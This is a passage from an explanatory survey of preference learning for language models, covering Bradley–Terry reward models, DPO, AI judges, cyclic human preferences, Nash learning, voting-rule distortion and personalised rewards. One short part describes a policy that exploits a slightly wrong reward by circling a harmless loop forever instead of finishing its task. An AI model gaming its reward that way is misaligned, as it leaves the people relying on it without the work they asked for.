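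However, an existing reward model supplied all the labels, with errors added by a formula, and the researchers trained small models on fixed features instead of training whole language models. The argument from order also doesn't fully apply when developers train a policy with a KL penalty, because the size of each score difference then determines how far the policy moves. Two reward models that rank every response identically can therefore produce different policies.

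*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* replaces the single score for each response with a probability for each of several ratings. The chance that response A beats response B is the chance that a rating drawn for A is higher than one drawn for B. Unlike a single score, these probabilities can show that some people love a response and others hate it. The method still learns from preference pairs, optionally with a label of good, normal or bad for each response.

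### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the policy itself to calculate the score. It starts from the same goal as RLHF. If π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives response y to prompt x, and π₀ is the starting model, RLHF maximises the average of

r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)),

where r is the reward and β sets the size of the KL penalty. The best possible policy has a known form:

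π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Nobody can calculate Z(x) in practice, because it is a sum over every possible response. But it is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from the other. Putting the difference into the usual loss gives

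−log σ( β log(π(c|x)/π₀(c|x)) − β log(π(r|x)/π₀(r|x)) ),

where c is the chosen response and r, inside π, is the rejected one. Training on this loss changes the policy directly.

A small β lets the policy move far from its starting point. With β = 0.1, a score gap of 2 requires the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's to grow by a factor of about 485 million. If each response is 100 tokens long, changing the probability of each token by only about 10% is enough.

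Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs the same human comparisons as a reward model and relies on the same Bradley–Terry assumption, but it does not require training a separate large reward model or using reinforcement learning. However, the policy learns only from the responses in the dataset, whereas a reward model can score new responses throughout training. Developers can reduce this disadvantage by collecting comparisons of the policy's latest responses, but someone has to judge those responses.

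### Judges that write out reasons

A language model can also act as the rater. Given a prompt and two responses, it writes an explanation and then a verdict. Developers call a model trained for this a generative reward model. Lambert writes that such judges tend to score below ordinary reward models on benchmarks, but this depends on the task. In JudgeBench's 2025 results, the reasoning model o3-mini, at its highest setting, got every coding comparison right, while the best Skywork model got 85.7% right. On knowledge questions, o3-mini scored 67.5% and the Skywork model 79.9%. Writing out reasons seems to help most when reasoning can establish the answer.

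Developers often train these judges by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 whenever the verdict matches a human preference label, so a random guess earns the reward half the time. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) tested how often judges reached the right verdict for bad reasons. It compared the judges' criticisms with those people wrote to explain their own choices in the HelpSteer3 dataset. Correct verdicts came with flawed criticism 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a small model trained as a judge. In mathematics, correct answers rarely came with invalid reasoning.

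The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to make the comparisons and checked this method on only 49 hand-labelled examples. A judge's sound criticism would also count as flawed if the human writer had not thought of it. Training still improved when they gave correct verdicts an extra reward for matching the main points of the human explanation. Because written explanations are expensive, they also trained a model to predict this extra reward for pairs that had only a preference label. This worked about as well as having human explanations for all the data.

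### AI labels, rubrics and checkable rewards

Developers can use a language model's comparisons of responses as training labels in place of human ones. Many public preference datasets contain such labels. The filtering experiments by Liu, Zeng and colleagues suggest that AI labeling works better when the model sees human-verified examples first, though the experiments used language models from 2025. Developers also need human comparisons to check whether an AI judge agrees with people.

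With a rubric, the developer lists what a good response should do, such as naming the current president and giving a source, and a judge checks each item instead of deciding which response is better. LMUnit, a rubric-based judge, scored 82.1% on RewardBench 2, two points below the Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2. Rubrics can improve human judgements too, since Skywork's raters did better with a written description of a good response. Somebody still has to choose the items and decide how much each one counts, and can test those decisions by checking whether the total score predicts which responses people prefer.

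When a program can check an answer, such as by running code against its tests, the reward needs no comparisons. Developers can also train reward models on the results of such checks. An outcome reward model estimates the chance that a solution is correct, and a process reward model classifies each step of the reasoning as correct, neutral or wrong. Lambert notes that developers sometimes pair a correct solution with an incorrect one and train on the pair with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, so a preference pair doesn't always record a human preference.

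## When one person's choices do not fit a single score

A reward model that gives each response a single score can represent only choices that follow one ranking, apart from noise. If it scores A above B and B above C, it must predict that the rater will usually pick A over C. But people who prefer A to B and B to C sometimes prefer C to A, even when they answer carefully.

### Tversky's gambles

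*Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) describes a sensible way of choosing that can produce circular preferences. An employer cares most about applicants' intelligence but does not trust small differences in IQ scores. If two applicants' scores differ by more than three points, the employer picks the one with the higher score, and otherwise the one with more experience. Suppose three applicants have IQs of 120, 123 and 126, and ten, six and two years of experience, respectively. The employer prefers the first to the second and the second to the third for their experience, but prefers the third to the first for intelligence.

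Tversky designed five gambles to bring out this pattern. The first paid $5.00 with a probability of 7/24. Each later gamble paid 25 cents less, but the probability of winning was 1/24 higher, so the last paid $4.00 with a probability of 11/24. The average winnings rose from $1.46 to $1.83. The cards showed the payoff as a number but the probability only as the black part of a disc, so the odds of neighbouring gambles were hard to tell apart.

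Tversky tested eighteen Harvard students in a preliminary session and kept the eight who mostly chose the higher payoff between neighbouring gambles but the better odds between the first and last. Over five weekly sessions, each of them chose 20 times between the gambles in every pair, with unrelated gambles mixed in to make earlier answers harder to remember. Six made cyclic choices. One student picked the higher payoff in 75% to 85% of choices between neighbours, but only 15% of the time between the first and last gambles. Afterwards the students said they were almost certain that their preferences were consistent.

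A Bradley–Terry model fitted to that student's 200 choices gives the five gambles nearly equal scores, and its predicted choice probabilities all lie between 47% and 56%. Predicting that the student will always pick the gamble with the higher score would be right 42% of the time, worse than guessing. Predicting the student's usual choice for each pair would be right 72% of the time.

How often students made cyclic choices depended on the spacing of the gambles. Among 36 other students, 13 met the screening test for cyclic choice with the original gambles, six when Tversky doubled the differences in probability, and eight when the payoffs differed by 10 cents instead of 25.

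### How common are true cycles?

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that a cycle in choices pooled over time is weak evidence that a person's preferences are cyclic. They describe a professor who always meets a student at whichever of three places is nearest. The professor teaches in a different building on each of three days, so the order of the places by distance changes from day to day. Over many weeks, the professor chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each two thirds of the time, yet has a consistent order on any given day.

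Changing orders can explain only a limited amount of cycling. If a person always has some consistent order in mind, then

P(A beats B) + P(B beats C) − P(A beats C) ≤ 1.

The professor's choices give exactly 1. A cycle in which each option beats the next 70% of the time gives 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.3 = 1.1, so changing orders alone cannot produce this cycle.

When Regenwetter and colleagues tested Tversky's data against this kind of limit, six of the eight students exceeded it, but only one by more than chance could easily explain. They repeated the experiment with 18 students they had not screened, updating the payoffs and adding two new sets of gambles. Two of the 54 sets of choices broke the limit significantly, about as many as chance alone would produce, and both came from the same student. The researchers estimate that their test would detect a violation 77% of the time on average, but that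 average covers many extreme patterns, and the test may miss milder cycles more often.

However, response times provide evidence that some cyclic choices reflect real preferences. In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) use the link between slow answers and weak preferences. They conclude that someone really prefers A to B only if, for every time limit, the person picked A within the limit at least as often as B. One participant chose a 41% chance of $400 over a 38% chance of $425 in 65% of trials, the $425 gamble over a 35% chance of $450 in 90%, and the $450 gamble over the $400 one in 60%. The response times confirmed all three preferences, so noise could not explain the cycle.

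The method was applied to two experiments with 90 people in total. It could determine every preference in 21% of possible cycles in the first experiment and 54% in the second. Of these, an average of 19% per person were true cycles in the first experiment and 14% in the second. Both experiments were designed to study cyclic choice, so the rates for ordinary options are probably lower. The method would also misread quick, impulsive mistakes as strong preferences. *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026) still describes violations of transitivity as rare and subject to debate.

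The dispute matters more to psychologists than to people who train reward models. Regenwetter and colleagues defend the professor's consistency, but no fixed set of three scores can reproduce the professor's choices. A rater whose standards shift from day to day causes the same problem as one with truly cyclic preferences.

### When a third option changes the choice

Scores also fail when the other available options affect how people compare two options. Itamar Simonson and Tversky demonstrated this in 1992 by offering people a choice between six dollars and an elegant pen. With only these two options, 36% took the pen. When the researchers added a less attractive pen, only 2% chose it, but the share choosing the elegant pen rose to 46%. Psychologists call this the attraction effect. The inferior pen probably makes the elegant one look better by comparison but doesn't do the same for the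 cash.

This is a more serious failure than the red-bus example, in which a new option takes most of its share from a near-duplicate. Luce's axiom requires the ratio of pen to cash choices to stay the same, but here it rose from 0.56 to 0.88. Random-impression models such as Thurstone's allow the ratio to change, but in them a new option can't raise another option's share unless it changes the impressions of the existing options. To fit these choices, a model must use scores that depend on which other options are present.

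Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, found both problems with the same kind of gamble. They based their lotteries on a mathematical paradox, which can be shown with three lotteries whose prizes are equally likely. A pays 2, 4 or 9, B pays 1, 6 or 8, and C pays 3, 5 or 7. All three pay 5 on average, yet A pays more than B in five of the nine possible combinations, B pays more than C in five, and C pays more than A in five. Someone who always picks the lottery more likely to pay more will therefore choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Butler and Pogrebna report that such cycles were sometimes the most common pattern, and that people's choices changed systematically when options were added or removed.

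When a rater ranks several responses together, as InstructGPT's raters did, a poor response in the set could change the order of two others. Splitting the ranking into pairs discards the information about which other responses were in the set. A third response is less likely to affect the choice when raters see only two at a time, although they may remember earlier ones.

### What fitting recovers

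Suppose a rater picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each 70% of the time, and sees every pair equally often. Each response wins half of its comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. It would make the same predictions for a rater who flips a coin, even though the best possible predictor would be right about this rater's choices 70% of the time.

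Pukdee and colleagues prove that fitting finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true choice probabilities in KL divergence, averaged over the pairs in the data. If p is the true chance that the rater picks the first response and q is the model's prediction, the divergence for one pair is

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

For the 70% cycle, this is 0.082 for every pair, using natural logarithms.

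The best-fitting single-score model can reverse a real preference. If a rater picks A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70% of the time, and C over A 60% of the time, A wins the most comparisons overall. The fitted model then predicts that A will beat C 57% of the time, although the rater usually picks C.

Because the average is over the pairs in the data, the fitted scores also depend on which pairs raters see. If they compare only A with B and B with C, the model fits both results perfectly and predicts that A will beat C 84% of the time, although the true figure in the original cycle is 30%. If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, the choice of pairs affects only how quickly the scores become accurate, but if it is wrong, the choice also changes the scores that the model converges to.

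Pukdee and colleagues also give the condition for an exact fit. For each prompt, every response must have a positive number h such that, for every pair that occurs in the data,

P(A beats B) / P(B beats A) = h(A) / h(B).

The score is then the logarithm of h. The values of h cancel around any loop of comparisons, so the odds must multiply to one. In the 70% cycle, they multiply to (7/3)³, or about 12.7.

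Choices are guaranteed to fit the Bradley–Terry model if, for each prompt, a developer draws the chosen response from a pool of good responses and independently draws the rejected one from a pool of bad responses. If a response makes up 8% of the good pool and 2% of the bad pool, its h is 8/2 = 4 and its score is log 4, or 1.39. Conversely, if choices fit the model, some pair of independent pools would produce the same choice probabilities, even if the developer collected the data differently.

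Editing a bad response into a good one breaks this independence, because the two share most of their text. The Bradley–Terry model can still suit such data. If every response appears in only one pair, the preferences cannot form a loop that contradicts the scores; the problem is instead that no comparisons link one pair to another. The risk of a loop is greater when edits build on one another. An editor might shorten a draft, soften its tone and then restore some missing detail. Each version would be recorded as better than the last, even though the final one is close to the original.

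### Several standards in one person

Cyclic answers may be a sign that a person is applying more than one standard. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) models a person who has several priorities, each with its own weight. In the paper's example, a runaway trolley will hit either the person's mother or 1,000 strangers. One priority is to save family and another is to save as many people as possible.

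The model adds up the evidence for each option separately. Let s₁ be the weighted evidence for the first option and s₂ the weighted evidence for the second. The person is indifferent if s₁ + s₂ is small, as when a trolley will hit either a plastic bag or an old sandwich. The person is torn if the total is large but the difference between s₁ and s₂ is small relative to it. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference, so it treats an indifferent person and a torn person alike if the difference is the same for both.

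This kind of indecision seems to be common in hard choices. Flanigan and Si examined interviews in which 20 people discussed who should receive a donated kidney. Eighteen went back and forth, said the choice was difficult, or showed some other sign of indecision in at least one of three comparisons.

Some priorities also concern a whole pattern of decisions, which single comparisons may not capture. Suppose a rule must give each of two goods to either Ann or Ben. A person cares mainly that each gets one, but slightly favours Ann, who is family. When asked who should get the first good, the person would choose Ben if Ann were getting the second, and Ann if Ben were. But the person isn't told who gets the second good, so these two cases cancel out and the slight preference for family decides the answer. The same happens for the second good. A system trained on these answers gives both goods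 to Ann, which is almost the opposite of what the person wanted. Flanigan and Si prove that in cases like this, no number of such comparisons can reveal how much the person cares about equality.

Their simulations tested the effect of forcing a torn or indifferent person to answer. Each simulated person chose between candidates described by five features, with a hidden weight on each feature. The learner selected informative questions and assumed that answers followed the Bradley–Terry model. Decisive answers did, but the researchers varied what the person did when undecided. The table gives the value lost by choosing with the learned weights, as a share of the difference in value between the best and worst choices.

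| What the person does when undecided | Loss on an average decision | Loss in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follows the most important priority that gives a clear answer | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picks the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The learned weights were therefore good enough for most decisions but could fail badly on unusual ones. Training a policy to maximise a learned score may lead to more of these unusual cases, so the average loss could understate the loss in RLHF.

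Letting people say they were undecided made the learned weights much more accurate. With moderate levels of indecision, the total error in the weights after 100 questions was 0.014, out of a maximum of 2. It was 0.16 when people made forced choices that followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and 0.34 when the learner discarded undecided answers. Undecided answers are informative because they show that the considerations nearly balance or hardly matter. Asking people whether they were torn or indifferent added almost nothing.

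Forced choices did better only when indecision was extremely common. However, the simulated people reported their indecision accurately, apart from some noise, whereas real raters might use the button to avoid thinking. The advantage of letting people report indecision could also shrink if the learner did not choose the questions.

### Judging behaviour by regret

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that people judge clips of behaviour by regret (the shortfall from the best possible behaviour), not by total reward as the usual model assumes.

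Suppose a robot loses one point per step until it reaches a goal. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts that a person has a 50% chance of choosing either one, although most people would surely prefer the first.

If chance plays no part in what happens, the regret of a clip is

regret = V(start) − (total reward in the clip + V(end)),

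where V is the highest total reward that the robot could still earn from a given position. If the robot starts five steps from the goal, V(start) is −5. The first clip ends three steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second ends seven steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Putting the difference in regret into the logistic function gives the first clip a 98% chance of winning.

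Knox and colleagues collected human comparisons in a simulated grid world. Regret predicted people's choices better than total reward did, and the rewards learned with it led to behaviour that better matched what people wanted. The evidence comes from one simple environment where actions had predictable results. The regret model also assumes that raters recognise the best behaviour, which may not hold for difficult tasks. When luck matters, people may judge the outcome instead of the decision, for example by preferring a clip in which someone buys a winning lottery ticket.

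The two models agree when both clips start in the same situation, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. Complete chatbot responses to the same prompt roughly meet these conditions, so the difference between the models matters mainly for short clips and unfinished work.

If people judge by regret but researchers fit total reward, the fitted "reward" for an action is its advantage, meaning its value compared with the best available action. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this mistake. A perfectly learned advantage is zero for the best action and negative for every other, so maximising it still leads to good behaviour. But if a small error gives a harmless loop a reward of 0.01 per step, a policy may gain more by going round the loop forever than by finishing the task.

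### Different rewards, same choices

Even if the model of how people choose is right, several rewards can explain the same comparisons. Adding two points to every step in the robot example raises the total for each two-step clip by four, so the predicted choices stay the same. But each step now earns one point instead of losing one, so the robot earns the most by never reaching the goal. Knox and colleagues prove that, for this and other reasons, even unlimited comparisons based on total reward may not identify a reward that leads to the right behaviour. They also prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret do identify such a reward.

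Perfectly consistent answers can make the problem worse, because the Bradley–Terry model uses occasional inconsistency to estimate how large the differences in reward are. If a rater compares three outcomes in pairs and always picks the better one, the choices are consistent with rewards of 1, 2 and 3, but also with rewards of 1, 2 and 100. A policy trained on the first set would choose the middle outcome for certain over a gamble with a 10% chance of the best outcome and a 90% chance of the worst, while a policy trained on the second would take the gamble.

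Other ambiguities are harmless. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for reaching a door. Developers could instead give it five points for crossing the middle of the room, take them away if it crosses back, and give it five more for reaching the door. Every complete trip from the far side then earns the same total as before, so the best route does not change. Skalse and colleagues classified such ambiguities in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023) and showed that whether they matter depends on what the reward is used for.

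### Learning preferences without a score

The main way to handle cyclic choices is to stop requiring a score for each response. Munos, Valko and colleagues proposed this in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). They train a preference model that takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the chance that a rater would pick the first. Because the model makes a separate estimate for each pair, it can predict a 70% chance that a rater would pick A over B, B over C, and C over A.

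The policy's goal also changes from earning the highest score to winning at least half of its comparisons against any other policy. A theorem in game theory guarantees that such a policy exists for a finite set of responses, provided it can choose among them at random. If two competitors both use this policy, they are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by switching to another.

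Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% and C beats A 60%. The fitted scores put A first, so a policy that always maximised the score would give A every time and lose to C in 60% of comparisons. The equilibrium policy gives A 40% of the time, B 20% and C 40%, and it wins half the time against each. If one response beats all the others, the equilibrium policy always gives that one. When the Bradley–Terry model is correct, this is the response with the highest score, so without a KL penalty the two methods agree.

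In practice, developers approach the equilibrium by training the policy against a version of itself, usually with a KL penalty. Munos and colleagues demonstrated their method on text summarisation.

This flexibility has several costs:

- Scoring 500 responses requires 500 evaluations, while comparing every pair requires 124,750. Developers can compare a sample instead, at the price of more noise.
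- An unrestricted preference model has a separate probability to learn for every pair. A neural network can share information between pairs, but it cannot assume that A beats C because A beats B and B beats C.
- The opponent changes during training, so progress is harder to measure than with a fixed reward.
- A policy that wins half its comparisons may still give poor responses if every available response is poor.

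Nash learning also does not recover priorities that the comparisons never captured, such as the wish for Ann and Ben to receive one good each. For a single rater, the case for Nash learning depends on how often that person's choices are cyclic. Evidence from gambles suggests that cycles are uncommon unless the options are designed to produce them. The case is stronger when developers pool many raters, because people with consistent but different preferences can produce a cycle when their choices are combined.

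## When people disagree with each other

Suppose three quarters of raters value response A one unit above B, and the other quarter value B five units above A. If all raters choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, the majority pick A 73.1% of the time and the minority pick it 0.7% of the time. A therefore wins about 55% of all votes (0.75 × 73.1% + 0.25 × 0.7%), and a reward model fitted to these votes scores A about 0.2 units above B. But the raters value B half a unit more than A on average (the mean of A minus B is 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 5 = −0.5).

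The fitted margin of 0.2 describes a rater who would pick A 55% of the time, and none of these raters would. Votes also barely depend on how strongly people feel once their preference is clear. If the minority valued B ten units above A instead of five, A's share would fall only from 55.0% to 54.8%. Both problems can arise even when no rater is inconsistent in the ways the previous section described.

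### Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a single set of scores means when raters want different things. They define an option's Borda count as the average probability that it wins a comparison:

Borda(A) = average over the options X of P(A beats X).

Zermelo showed that if raters compare all pairs equally often, and the model can give each option any score, the fitted scores rank the options by total wins. With many raters, counting wins is also a voting rule called Borda count, in which each ballot gives an option one point for every option ranked below it.

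This rule can overturn a majority. Suppose three raters rank three responses A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and all five vote according to their rankings. A beats both B and C with 60% of the votes. But B beats C with every vote, so B wins 70% of its comparisons overall, A wins 60% and C wins 20%. The fitted Bradley–Terry model puts B first and predicts that A would beat B only 42% of the time. Without C, A would have come first, but C is a slightly worse version of B and gives B easy wins.

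The three supporters of A can change this result by lying. If they claim to prefer C to B, A wins 60% of its comparisons, C 50% and B 40%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters who want to influence a reward model therefore have a reason to misreport their preferences.

The paper's main example is a company that trains a chatbot to help high school students apply to college. The company asks customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Most customers come from richer families and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. This helps the majority slightly and greatly harms the students who need the money.

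Even when people disagree, the fitted scores rank the options by average value if people's deviations from that average are independent and follow the same reasonably well-behaved distribution for every option. The Pell Grant example breaks this condition because opinions about the grant vary far more than opinions about ordinary advice. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover this ranking from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data.

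### How far short of the best average?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much this can reduce average value. In their model, each person values each response between 0 and 1 and picks A over B with probability σ(β(u(A) − u(B))), where u is the person's value and β sets how reliably choices follow values. The opening example fits this model with β = 5 and value gaps of 0.2 and 1. A method's distortion is the best achievable average value divided by the average value the method achieves, in the worst possible population and with unlimited data.

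If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β)).

For a person who picks their least favourite response over their favourite 1% of the time, β is about 4.6 and D is 2.34.

| Method | Worst case with no KL limit, β = 4.6 | Worst case with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | at least 2.34 | at least 2.34 |
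| Nash learning | 2.34 | 2.34 |
| RLHF or DPO | above 2.34, at most 5.5 | can grow exponentially with β |

The proof of the lower bound uses a population whose votes carry no information. Suppose 19% of people value one special response at 1 and the others at 0, while the remaining 81% value the special response at 0 and the others at 0.1. With β = 4.6, every response wins half of its comparisons against every other. The special response has an average value of 0.19 and the others have 0.08, but nobody could identify it from single votes.

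RLHF can do much worse when raters mostly judge responses that the policy cannot produce. Suppose 96% of people value response C at 1, A at 0.22 and B at 0, and the other 4% value only B, at 1. B beats C 4.9% of the time and A beats C 4.6% of the time. If nearly all comparisons involve C, B gets a higher fitted score than A, although A is worth about five times as much on average. This does no harm if the policy can produce C, but if the starting model almost never does, the KL limit keeps the policy from producing it often, and RLHF moves the policy towards B. Nash learning avoids this problem because it compares the policy with alternatives it could adopt.

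These are worst cases, and developers often have raters compare the policy's own responses, which makes such a mismatch less likely. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can perform when the comparisons come from the starting model. Distortion is a ratio, so it also depends on what counts as zero. In the population with the special response, a distortion above 2 corresponds to a loss of only 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1.

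### Asking the same person again

Asking more people does not make up for having only one answer from each. The opening population and one in which everybody values A 0.2 above B both give A 55% of the votes, so single votes cannot distinguish them, however many are collected. Yet B has the higher average value in the opening population, while A does in the other. A second, independent answer from each person would distinguish them, because 70% of people in the opening population would give the same answer twice, compared with 50.5% in the other.

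In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) ask how many repeated comparisons it takes to rank chatbots by their average value across people and tasks. They draw a person and a task at random, and the person compares the same two chatbots on that task d times. The difficulty of ranking depends on Δ, the smallest gap in average value between any two chatbots.

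If a person picks A over B with probability p, the difference in value for that person is log(p/(1 − p))/β. The chance that A wins w of d answers, in a given order, is p^w (1 − p)^(d−w). This is a polynomial in p of degree at most d, so d answers per person reveal only the population averages of p, p² and so on up to p^d, even with unlimited people. The log-odds are not a polynomial in p, and Aiyer and Shao construct two populations that agree on all d averages but have opposite rankings. The gap in value that can go undetected this way shrinks exponentially as d grows, so detecting a gap of Δ requires the number of answers per person to grow like log(1/Δ) in the worst case.

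That many repeats are also enough, because the log-odds can be written as an infinite sum:

log(p/(1 − p)) = sum over k = 1, 2, 3, … of (p^k − (1 − p)^k)/k.

Each term is easy to estimate because p^k is the probability that A wins the first k comparisons. The error from stopping after d terms shrinks exponentially with d. The obvious method, which fits a value gap to each person's answers and averages the results, does much worse. It limits each estimate to the possible range, so when the true gap is at the top of that range, errors can only lower the estimate. This bias shrinks like 1/√d, so the method needs on the order of 1/Δ² repeats.

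For each person and task, Aiyer and Shao's randomised method draws a random number K, usually small, and asks for only K comparisons. The k-th comparison adds 1/k to the estimate if A has won every time so far, subtracts 1/k if A has lost every time, and otherwise adds nothing. The method divides each term by the probability that K is at least k, to compensate for the people it stopped asking earlier. The average number of repeats stays constant as Δ shrinks, although a few people still have to answer many times. In simulations with five chatbots and gaps from 0.06 down to 0.002, the average was between 1 and 2.24.

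The constant in "order log(1/Δ)" depends heavily on β. For a gap of 0.01, the error bound behind the randomised method requires a maximum of about 18 repeats if β is 1, but more than 400 if β is 4.6, though fewer may be enough in practice. The number of people and tasks still grows like 1/Δ². A more basic problem is that the theory assumes repeated answers are independent, but people remember what they said, and someone who repeats their first answer provides no new information.

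Existing data fall far short of this design. Aiyer and Shao note that Chatbot Arena's January 2024 dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. Users write their own prompts and the site picks the chatbots, so few of those votes can have repeated the same comparison. The site ranks chatbots with a single Bradley–Terry model, and Gölz and colleagues warn that in the worst case its top chatbot could be several times less useful on average than another one. Response times may be an easier source of the missing information, since Echenique and colleagues' method, described earlier, needs only one timed answer per person.

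### Modelling the spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues address disagreement by fitting a distribution of scores to each response. The simpler version gives each response a mean and a standard deviation, and computes choice probabilities using Thurstone's formula with uncorrelated impressions. A wide distribution suggests that people disagree about the response or judge it by different standards.

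They tested this on the HH-RLHF dataset, in which some raters chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The training data did not include which instruction applied to each pair. The responses themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data, 77% for the harmlessness data and 53% for the two combined, so the method detected the conflict between the instructions without those labels.

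The researchers then tested the reward models on jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and measured how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. The reward models in the last two rows give each response a probability for each of several possible scores.

| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
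| Helpfulness data, single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness data, single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Combined data, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Combined data, mean of the distribution | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Combined data, lowest 1% of the distribution | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from using a pessimistic score to reject responses that some raters would probably find terrible. Modelling the spread did not help by itself. Pessimism makes sense for dangerous requests, but for poems it would probably favour ones that nobody hates over ones that some people love. No policy was trained on any of these scores, and the conflict was between two sets of instructions rather than between people's tastes.

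### Personal reward models

A developer could instead give each person a separate reward model. Training one from scratch takes far too many comparisons, so most methods assume that people weigh the same few qualities differently:

reward for person i = λ(i,1) φ₁(x,y) + λ(i,2) φ₂(x,y) + …,

where the φs are base rewards learned from everyone and the λs are personal weights. One person might put a large positive weight on brevity and another a negative one. Raters do not have to name the qualities, as *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) points out, because training finds them from the choices.

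*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) tested such a method on 28 volunteers. Each volunteer made 15 comparisons, which the researchers used to estimate that person's weights. Each then made 15 more, choosing between an ordinary GPT-4o response and a personalised one. The volunteers chose the personalised response 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). In tests with simulated users, 15 answers to questions chosen to be informative gave the same accuracy as more than 40 answers to random questions.

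The base rewards came from language models simulating people with assigned preferences, such as a preference for long answers. The volunteers also never saw a response tailored to someone else, so some of the 67% may come from changes that most people would have liked.

Later work on human data makes this a serious possibility. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) splits each person's weights into a shared part and a personal part. It uses two datasets that record who made each choice, PRISM and Community Alignment. On Community Alignment, the full model predicted choices 3.0 percentage points more accurately than an existing reward model, but removing the personal part changed its accuracy by less than 0.1 points. For new people, weights learned from five comparisons were 1.2 points less accurate than the shared weights.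 With more comparisons, they matched the shared weights but did not beat them.

A weak method could also fail to find real differences, so Eldagla and colleagues tested theirs by adding opposite preferences for two groups to the PRISM data. Accuracy rose from 54% to about 83%, so the method would probably have detected strong, simple personal tastes. It might have missed weaker tastes, or tastes that the reward model's features represent differently. Raters often disagree, but much of that disagreement may depend on the particular prompt rather than on tastes that carry over from one prompt to the next.

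Eldagla and colleagues also explain the high accuracy of an earlier method, *LoRe* (2025), which learns a few weights for each new person in much the same way. LoRe's released code stored chosen responses as plain text and rejected ones as lists, so the rejected responses could be identified by their extra brackets and quotation marks. Fixing this lowered accuracy from about 98% to 59%, no better than the reward model LoRe started from.

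Comparisons may not be the best evidence of personal taste. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026), a system given a person's past writing or activity, but none of their comparisons, did as well as the best method based on weighted base rewards, measured by how closely the selected text overlapped with a reference text. Personalised answers are also hard to judge. The reward models trained in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) had a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with human ratings of such answers, and trained raters agreed only moderately with one another.

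An accurate personal reward model can still lead to a poor policy. In *To Go Far, Go Together*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained simulated robots for scripted users who wanted different speeds or movements. Some users' reward models were much harder to learn from than others'. Starting each user's training from a policy already trained for someone else raised average satisfaction to between 1.2 and 2.1 times that of the best alternative. Most of the gain came from users whom ordinary training had served badly.

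Tailoring responses to groups is a compromise between one policy for everyone and one for each person. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) learn a single policy whose responses depend on a person's known group memberships. They prove that it achieves the bound D within every named group at once, even if the groups overlap. One comparison per person is enough if each group has enough people. If members of a group share a favourite response, the group's distortion approaches 1.

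They tested this on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person. A distortion of 1 means a group does as well as it would with its best fixed mix of coffees. The worst-off group's distortion averaged 1.08 with the new method and 1.28 with Nash learning. Serving the four coffees equally often gave 1.12, which is better than Nash learning. Nash learning improved the average for the whole population but left several groups worse off. The researchers chose the groups by judgement after looking at some of the data, so arbitrary groups might benefit less.

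### Voting rules with stated properties

Another approach starts from properties that any fair way of combining votes should have. Two common ones are:

- **Pareto optimality:** if everyone prefers A to B, the scores should put A above B.
- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if the majority's choices on all pairs fit one ranking, the scores should give that ranking.

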